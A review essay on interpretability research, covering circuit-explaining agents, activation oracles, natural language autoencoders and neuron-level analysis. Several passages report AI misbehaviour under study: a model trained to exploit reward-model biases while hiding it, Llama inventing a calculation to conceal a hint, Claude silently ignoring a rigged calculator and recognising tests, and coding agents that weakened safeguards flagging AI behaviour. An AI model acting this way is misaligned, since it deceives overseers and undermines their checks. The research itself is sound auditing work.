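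Automated annotation makes it practical to search many graphs for interesting ones. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, which would take a researcher six months to a year by hand, at one to two hours per graph. They had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was, then read the top ten themselves. Two seemed worth reporting. In one, the model continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and river features are active although the text has not mentioned water. The model goes on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", so Patel and colleagues suggest that it was planning ahead. It may instead simply associate "North Fork" with rivers, and further experiments would be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

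People wrote the criteria for "interesting" in this search and the detailed instructions on what makes a useful group. For the Dallas prompt, for example, the annotator may merge the neighbouring southern states but should keep Texas separate. Researchers make this judgement once for all the graphs instead of once for each, which saves a lot of work.

### Agents that run their own experiments

Neither pipeline chooses which experiment to do next, as Wang and colleagues had to when they traced the indirect-object circuit. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues tested agents that choose their own experiments. They needed circuits with known explanations, so they used 84 small transformers that earlier researchers had trained to carry out short programs, with each component doing a known step. One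 of these transformers reads a list of letters and reports what fraction so far have been "x". An MLP in its first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks.

The HyVE agent receives the circuit's components and some example inputs and outputs. For each component, it looks at the activations, proposes a role, and writes and runs code to test the proposal. In the fraction model, it proposed that the MLP detects "x" and tested this by swapping the MLP's activations between "x" tokens and others. The output changed as if the letters themselves had been swapped. If a test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times. It then assigns each component one of five general roles and describes what each component does and what the whole circuit computes.

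The table gives results for four language models running HyVE. Model judges graded the descriptions and the accounts of the whole task, and their grades agreed well with human grades on a sample. People graded the test plans for 17 components. The last column comes from a separate trial on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers.

| Model | Right role | Description (0 to 1) | Right task | Code ran | Test plan (0 to 2) | Llama components right |
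|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 | Not tested |

The role scores look better than they are, because 72 of the 163 components share one role, so an agent that always guessed it would be right 44% of the time. Descriptions are harder, and no model averaged above 0.59 on them.

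The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. Most of the problems arose when they tested those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Typical bugs were arrays of the wrong shape, misuse of the software library, and miscounting positions because of the special token at the start of the text. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests often covered only part of the hypothesis.

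The worst cases combined an uninformative hypothesis with a test that could not refute it. For example, one small transformer multiplies every number in a list by the list's length, using an MLP to compute the length. An agent concluded that the MLP "applies a non-linear transformation to each token", which is true of any MLP, and planned to test this by ablating the MLP's three most active neurons.

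In the Llama trial, Gemini made a more serious mistake. It often treated components as causes when they carried information about the answer but removing them made no difference. Gemini had given the best descriptions of the small transformers, so success on artificial circuits may be weak evidence of success on natural ones, although the trial's ten components are a small sample.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same Claude model but without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, about 77% of the time. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, which could not be seen from its final answers alone. In 12 it relied only on observation, and in four it inferred the answer from the examples without loading the model.

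### Published circuits as an answer key

For large models there is no program to check an explanation against, so the obvious test is whether an agent reaches the same conclusions as human researchers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) built such a test from six published circuits, including the indirect-object and greater-than circuits. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, received each circuit's components and 20 prompts. It could read attention patterns, patch activations and write new prompts, and it used these tools about 14 times per component. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published ones.

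The agent did fairly well, but running its own experiments gave it no measurable advantage over a version of Claude that saw a fixed set of results and answered once. Haklay and colleagues looked into why and found problems with the test.

Claude already knew one of the answers, the indirect-object circuit. When asked about it directly, Claude correctly listed the three Name Movers, the four S-Inhibition Heads and the four Induction Heads by layer and number. It made small mistakes elsewhere, such as adding two heads to the Duplicate Token group. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit. Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, and it usually didn't use the original paper's terms, so a reader of its reports could easily have missed that it already knew the circuit. For other circuits, it could often guess a plausible mechanism from the task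 alone.

Haklay and colleagues tested how much Claude relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with scrambled copies. Accuracy on the indirect-object circuit hardly changed until the scrambled portion exceeded 70%, then fell sharply. The fall shows that Claude was using the evidence. The earlier stability could mean that it was also relying on memory, or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

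The published answers can also be wrong, and in one case the agent would have lost marks for a correct conclusion. Earlier researchers had labelled a head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

They therefore propose a measure that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The size of the change gives a distance between the two heads. If a is a head's average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group, its score is

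(b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4 scores 0.75. A negative score means the head fits better in another group. On the indirect-object circuit, the human-made groups averaged 0.21, the agent's groups 0.03 and random groups −0.28. On a circuit for completing acronyms, the best automatic grouping scored 0.30 and the human-made one 0.16.

This measure can use any amount of computation and can favour a grouping that people did not think of. But it evaluates only how the heads are grouped. An agent could group the heads perfectly and describe every group wrongly, so the descriptions, which are what people read, need a separate check.

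### Agents as research labour

Newer models have overtaken those used in these studies, so current agents would presumably write better code. The best evidence on how much of researchers' work agents can take over comes from other kinds of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how coding agents were speeding up the company's own work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the increase does not measure ability alone.

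This weakens the premise that researchers' hours grow slowly while computation gets cheaper, because computation can now do some of the researchers' work. It also weakens the case against manual circuit analysis. HyVE and the agent from Haklay and colleagues work much as Wang and colleagues did. If agents can do this well, a shortage of people is no longer a reason to abandon the method.

But success varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. None of these figures is specifically about interpretability. Mistakes in interpretability can be harder to notice than problems in a training run, which are usually visible, because a wrong account of an attention head can look as convincing as a right one.

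*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the ability to choose experiments and learn from the results, a skill closer to circuit analysis. Models and human experts directed the same coding agent on eight AI research tasks, each with up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The best expert attempt used 2.3 times as much chip time as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A Claude run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

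Those tasks have a quick and reliable score, which explanations of circuits lack. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score in versions of four tasks, so the model had to devise its own measure of progress. These versions resemble interpretability more than the other tasks do. On them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the fall was not statistically significant. The 0.54 is also a lower bound, because the experts could see the score.

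The strongest experts measured how much results vary by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In circuit analysis, this habit could lead to wrong conclusions, since Sheng and Fu found that the overlap between two circuits almost vanished when they broke ties at random. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no newly invented method among 540 of the models' submissions, though the experts did not invent any either.

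*TasteVal* does not cover the choice of problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among researchers. *rTaste* (2026) reports that agents are worse at judging their own proposed experiments than at carrying out other parts of research. It also cites an assessment of four leading AI companies by the evaluator METR, which found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas.

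People would therefore still choose which behaviours to explain, and would still review the explanations. Reviewing might be manageable. In the earlier illustration with 10,000 behaviours, 100 researchers dividing the work would finish in two and a half weeks if each explanation took an hour to review. But an hour is enough only if mistakes are easy to spot, and the Claude Code trial suggests that reviewers would have to check the record of experiments as well as the conclusion. They may also have to consider whether the agent did the work in good faith. EconoTimes mentions an OpenAI incident report from October 2026, in which two of the company's coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

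## Models trained to describe another model's activations

HyVE and the other agents that explain circuits are general-purpose language models with no special training in reading activations. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the indirect-object study, wants to train models specifically to read them. He calls the idea "scalable end-to-end interpretability" and considers it the approach closest to Sutton's lesson. Researchers would train an assistant, with as much data as possible, on a task that it can do well only by learning about another network's internals, such as predicting the effect of an intervention or finding the neurons that switch a behaviour off. They would also have to make what the assistant learned available to people, for example by forcing the information through a channel that people can read.

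The task is attractive because a prediction about a model's behaviour is right or wrong, which gives a clear score that explanations usually lack. Steinhardt also hopes to combine the aim of fully understanding a network with Google DeepMind's preference for practical tasks, since predicting well would require a thorough understanding of the network and people would ask the assistant practical questions. On this view, sparse features are useful because people can inspect them, whether or not they solve superposition.

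The choice of task matters because much of a model's behaviour is predictable from its prompt. An assistant could therefore score well on many tasks without learning anything about the network.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built an assistant of this kind for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with Steinhardt as a co-author. It has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder resembles a top-k sparse autoencoder: it has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts and keeps the 16 most active at each token. If a is Llama's activation, the encoder passes on

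a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trainable weights. It never sees the original activation, only a′.

To train the pair, the researchers cut passages of web text into three pieces of 16 tokens each. Llama reads the first two pieces, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third, so this stage needs no labeled data. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor its concepts to the answer.

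In one jailbreak test, the user asks Llama to complete a story about a student who dreams of a lesson on a dangerous subject. The decoder received a sparse list of concepts from the prompt alone and had to say what the assistant was thinking about. It named the harmful act 50% of the time, while every other method, including asking Llama, stayed below 30%. On a more complicated jailbreak, the decoder's success rate more than tripled when it received the full activations instead of the list. The list lets people check the decoder's answers, but it can also omit information the decoder needs.

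In another test, the researchers asked Llama for large prime numbers and gave it the answers as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder usually revealed the hint, but the version without the sparse list again did best. LatentQA, an earlier method that trains a model to answer questions about full activations, was a close second.

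The list is most useful for checking surprising answers. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such cases. Date-related concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time, and earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error. A second case is less convincing. The decoder attributed about half of Llama's refusals of harmful requests to legal liability, and in 48 of 50 cases the description of a top concept mentioned legal contexts. But that description also covers full stops and references to future events, and no intervention tested whether the concept causes refusals.

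More training data made the decoder better at detecting jailbreaks and hints. The encoder's concepts also became easier to describe, but this improvement levelled off between 72 and 144 million tokens. OpenAI had trained its GPT-4 autoencoder on nearly 300 times as many. Sparse autoencoders with 50 active features overtook the new encoder once both had trained on more than 36 million tokens. Huang and colleagues suspect that the encoder stops improving because predicting text is too easy. They found a similar plateau in autoencoders trained to preserve Llama's predictions, which suggests that the training objective is the cause.

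### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, did without the sparse list and concentrated on variety in the training data. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations inserted into its own residual stream. If v is the activation under study and h is the oracle's own stream at a placeholder token, the researchers replace h with

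h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the inserted vector the same length as h, so the oracle can take activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without further adjustment.

It trains on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a model's hidden instructions, such as an order to talk like a pirate;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive;
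- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

Examples of the last kind can come from any text, and they made up about 60% of the total.

The main tests required the oracle to report information that was in neither the prompt nor its training data. Earlier researchers had made 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that play the game Taboo, each giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For hidden instructions written in code, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. On two of three secret-keeping tasks, it matched or beat the best method that did not use the model's internals.

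The effect of data was close to what Sutton would predict. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, the oracle did best when trained on all three kinds of example. When the researchers kept the total at 400,000 examples, including the text-prediction task still improved most results, and increasing the total to a million improved them further. Training also took little compute. The oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, about a twentieth of what Ameisen and colleagues estimated for a transcoder on a much smaller model.

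Karvonen and colleagues call this "black-box interpretability" because the oracle gives answers without showing how it reached them. They report that it often guesses wrongly and does not signal when it is unsure. They also found that simple prompting also worked well for detecting hallucinations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies faults in the conversational data and in the text-prediction task. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better task that needs no labels, so more examples of the current kind may not be enough.

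### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs someone to ask it the right question. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe an activation without one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer V receives an activation h and writes a description. The reconstructor R sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

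loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Like a sparse autoencoder, this method learns by reconstructing activations, but it represents each activation as a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of features. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by trial and error. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

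This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore prepared both models with summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of a passage. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to the style of those summaries. The researchers concede that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

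This preparation gave a reconstruction score of 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Full training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount to the score.

The team tested some descriptions by changing Claude's activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activation. With a strong enough change, Claude stopped using "rabbit", but it successfully switched to a new rhyme only about half the time.

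The descriptions also exposed a fault in Anthropic's training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions showed that it had identified the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. They doubt anyone would have thought to ask an oracle a question that would have revealed this.

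### Auditing a misaligned model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model from Anthropic's earlier auditing game, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on text about an invented Oxford study. The study lists 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes because, according to the study, reward models prefer this.

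An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model, with different tools in different runs. To win, it had to discover that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just notice the odd behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders found features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

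The autoencoder had trained only on generic text, so it was not just retrieving the Oxford study from its own training data. But its two parts began as copies of the misaligned model, which had already learned about the study. In a real audit, a developer with the model's weights could also start from copies of the model.

Other features of the test made it easier than a real audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the broader concept. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the old rules had undervalued. When agents could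 search only the pretraining documents, which included the fake study, they did well and the autoencoder added nothing.

The result is still an advance over sparse autoencoders on this task, and Anthropic has used the method in audits before releasing models. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested on 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using such figures only for comparison, because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample.

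### Invented descriptions

Many of the details in these descriptions are false. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They used a language model to split each description into claims and check them against the source text. For every autoencoder, more than 75% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. One passage said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names as Hart's real name, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

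Yet the description correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name. Another model, using only the descriptions, could pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96.6% of the time. Reconstruction rewards any description that helps recover the activation, and a wrong name can help if it indicates the right kind of passage. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

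Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues show this with activations that all have length 1. If μ is the average of the activations that fit a description, the lowest expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The table shows how well an ideal reconstructor could recover it from different descriptions.

| Description | Average of what remains | Lowest expected error |
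|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Left or right" | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Right or up" | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| "Right" | (1, 0) | 0 |

Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right. The descriptions "left or right" and "right or up" each rule out half the possibilities, but the original method gives no reward for "left or right" because the two directions cancel out. Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, which gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise, so "left or right" becomes useful. The new objective still doesn't require claims to be true, but in tests on three models, false claims grew less during training than with the original method, and the descriptions remained about as informative.

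Anthropic's researchers acknowledge the problem and advise readers to look for themes instead of trusting details. They found that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. They also found that deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this pattern was too noisy to verify individual claims. Both findings concern claims about the text, which a reader can check by reading it. An auditor mainly wants to know what the model was thinking, which can't be checked that way.

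Another remedy is to reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. When they did it only briefly at the end, the claims became more accurate but not much vaguer.

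### Reading the activations or guessing from the text

A true description may still reveal nothing about the network. An activation contains a lot of information about the prompt, so the explainer can recover what the prompt said, which researchers call "text inversion", and then answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses. A model trained on LatentQA's data answered 64% correctly from Llama's activations, and Llama also scored 64% when given the prompt and the question as text. With Ministral, the score was 61% from activations and 68% from the text. When the explainer had knowledge that the model under study lacked, it tended to give its own answer.

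Researchers working with Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan looked for cases in which text inversion could not help. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, they describe the promise of oracles as "interpretability via the bitter lesson", but their results were mostly poor. They gave Qwen3 32B problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, then selected identical phrases from its reasoning in the two cases. An oracle that read Qwen's internal state should have distinguished them, but the one they tested gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. When they asked another oracle about topics that Chinese models censor, it sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, probably because its training had weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen.

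In one encouraging result from the same tests, the researchers added a weak "pirate" direction to Qwen's activations, which left its text almost unchanged. A language model reading the text did not detect the change, but the oracle did.

The Taboo models also provide evidence against text inversion, because the secret word never appears in their text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied autoencoders to Taboo models they had not been trained on, and the descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) recovered the word for most of its Taboo models by describing the difference between each one's activations and the original model's.

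Bazzani and Mossing found a less artificial example. Qwen3-8B was better at identifying an essay writer's native language, estimating when prose was written and guessing bloggers' ages from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The activations therefore held information that Qwen could not easily report. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger model may not need the activations for such questions.

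A harder test is whether these tools help explain a model's behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had agents investigate unexpected behaviour by editing prompts. In one case, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether the model misstated the function's range. Other agents then had to predict whether an edit would make a large difference. The paper counts a claimed effect as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed by at most 15. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

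The experiments were more useful as training data. Models trained on the experiments' outcomes could also predict whether a hint had influenced an answer on unfamiliar datasets. This supports Steinhardt's idea of training on checkable predictions, but does not show that making such predictions requires reading activations.

### More training and longer transcripts

Bazzani and Mossing tracked several measures of usefulness while training autoencoders for Qwen3-8B. All of them improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about how Qwen solved maths problems and when a text was written. Recovery of secret words improved for most of the training. More computation therefore improved reconstruction but only sometimes made the autoencoders more useful to an auditor. Sparse autoencoders had the same problem,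 in that lower reconstruction error did not always make them more useful.

Changing the input helped more consistently. The original autoencoder reads one layer, but information can be easier to find in other layers. Bazzani and Mossing gave their autoencoder activations from 28 layers, which made it better at finding certain secret words and about as good or better on the other tests.

Compute is another limit. Training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, after the initial preparation. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider transcripts much longer than that impractical, and agents' records are often far longer. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This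 made it easier to tell when Qwen was inventing a result, because the sign was present throughout the invented passage, but harder to find secret words, which showed up mainly at one token.

### What a model represents and how it computes

The explainers are large networks that nobody has explained either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their two models had developed a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information. But the researchers still can't tell which part of an activation produced a description, or whether the verbalizer added an inference of its own. The sparse list in Predictive Concept Decoders was meant to reduce this problem, but it sometimes hurt performance.

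Even an accurate description usually covers only what a model represents at one point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their method cannot currently show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm a model uses. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. To check whether that earlier answer had determined the output, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which showed that the earlier answer influenced the output more than the tool's result did.

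A description of GPT-2 small's activations at the end of an indirect-object sentence might include the model's prediction, "Mary", but it would not show that some heads steer others away from "John". Some of the tasks Steinhardt suggests, such as predicting the effects of intervening on a network's internals, would require an assistant to learn more about such mechanisms. None of these three systems was trained on a task like that.

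## The return to individual neurons in 2026

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and trained explainers all put a second network between the researcher and the model. Researchers accepted this because single neurons looked unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that they had given up on neurons too early, a decision he had helped persuade them to make. *Zoom In*, which he wrote with Olah and others, presented the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and he later started OpenAI's project to explain GPT-2's neurons automatically.

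### The cat neuron and the dog circuit

To find out what a neuron in an image model detects, researchers often have a program adjust an image until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. Cammarata now thinks these artificial images misled him. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article about his essay from the Chinese technology news site Leiphone, the training images include so many cats and dogs that fur and whiskers appear in the artificial image whatever the neuron detects. Cammarata made the program stay closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked at the images that suppress it most. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes, such as a fox's face, a flame or the pointed front of a car, and is suppressed by round things such as wheels and balls. Olah and colleagues had looked for a shared property like this without success.

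They had also found a car detector that fed into several neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network stored the car signal across unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera symmetrically, as dogs in photographs often do. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

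### InceptionV1 retrained

Two misread examples don't show that neurons in general are readable. Cammarata's main evidence that neurons in image models are generally readable comes from retraining InceptionV1, the network in which he and his colleagues had found both examples. He kept its size and training data the same but added later improvements designed to help deep layers learn. Almost no neuron in the original network's last layer was easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the retrained version. He concludes that flaws in the old architecture had overloaded the later layers, and that weak tools made them look even harder to interpret.

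Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size, although the superposition hypothesis predicts that smaller networks should have messier neurons. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds. Leiphone reports that in a more extreme test, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at particular angles.

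The ten-neuron test is less decisive than it looks, because the superposition hypothesis may also predict a few broad, clean neurons for curves. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, superposition appeared only when concepts were rare, and curves appear in most photographs.

Leiphone also reports that Cammarata told readers better models are easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automatically scored units in 835 image models and found the opposite tendency. Both could be right, since Cammarata changed one network's architecture while keeping its size and data fixed, whereas the 835 models differ in many ways.

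### What counts as one job

In language models, Cammarata looks at each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Most current models use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights, g and u, and compute

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the residual stream and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. If g · x is 3 and u · x is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u · x is −2 instead, it is about −5.7. If g · x is −3, the gate is almost closed, and the activation is only about 0.3 in size either way. The neuron then adds a times a fixed vector to the stream, so its positive and negative activations push the model in opposite directions. Cammarata calls them the neuron's two poles.

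In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. They found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters. In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and OpenAI's project counted about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the rules for counting have all changed since then, so the comparison can't show how much easier to interpret the networks themselves have become.

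Whether a neuron counts as responding to one concept or several depends on how weak an activation must be before the researcher ignores it. A neuron for the *Titanic* is also weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, and one for Donald Trump is weakly active on MAGA hats. The researcher could set the cut-off at a percentile of all of a neuron's activations or at a fraction of its strongest one.

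Tools also make mistakes. One listed unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only the preceding text and missed that the next word was often "boat". Cammarata examined small samples more closely and found that, judging by their strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against treating any of these figures as precise, and says he kept a rough number in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without one.

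He attributes most of the apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts responding to something related to what it already detects, then to something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who sees only the first and last stages will think they are unrelated. InceptionV1's original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, but even the least interpretable neurons he could find there had spread into neighbouring concepts.

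A chain of associations can connect almost any two things, which is a problem for this explanation. In an example from Leiphone, a neuron for rapeseed flowers comes to respond to yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and eventually broccoli. Someone who knew only the first and last concepts could invent a similar path for a neuron that mixed concepts at random. Cammarata's evidence is better where he has watched a neuron develop during training. A useful control would be to ask people to explain randomly paired concepts in the same way and see how often they succeed. Even a neuron with a sensible history makes a circuit harder to read, because the reader still has to work out whether spelling or home repairs activated it.

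### Strong and weak activations

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, reported more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such models, a layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

To test how many activations the model needs, Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero for each token. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A model with a loss of 2 nats per token would then give the right token about 6% less probability on average.

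They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for "tornado". The modes reflect what a neuron does in the network, so texts on different topics can belong to the same mode. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

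In the third set of tests, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model that saw only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy, because a judge that knows a neuron detects Colorado can reject a random passage about cooking. A passage about Utah would test the description better.

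In the harder simulation test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the rise in loss from removing the neuron these predictions could reverse. On average, the predictions reversed 73% of the rise that the researchers considered reversible. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was reversible, a simulation that reversed 0.0058 would score 73%. Unlike OpenAI's correlation score from 2023, this measure gives more credit for predicting activations that have a larger effect on the loss. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

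*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) explains why such controls matter. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper points out that many interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and it calls on researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives. Tigges and colleagues do compare neurons with random directions, which is a more demanding control than random text.

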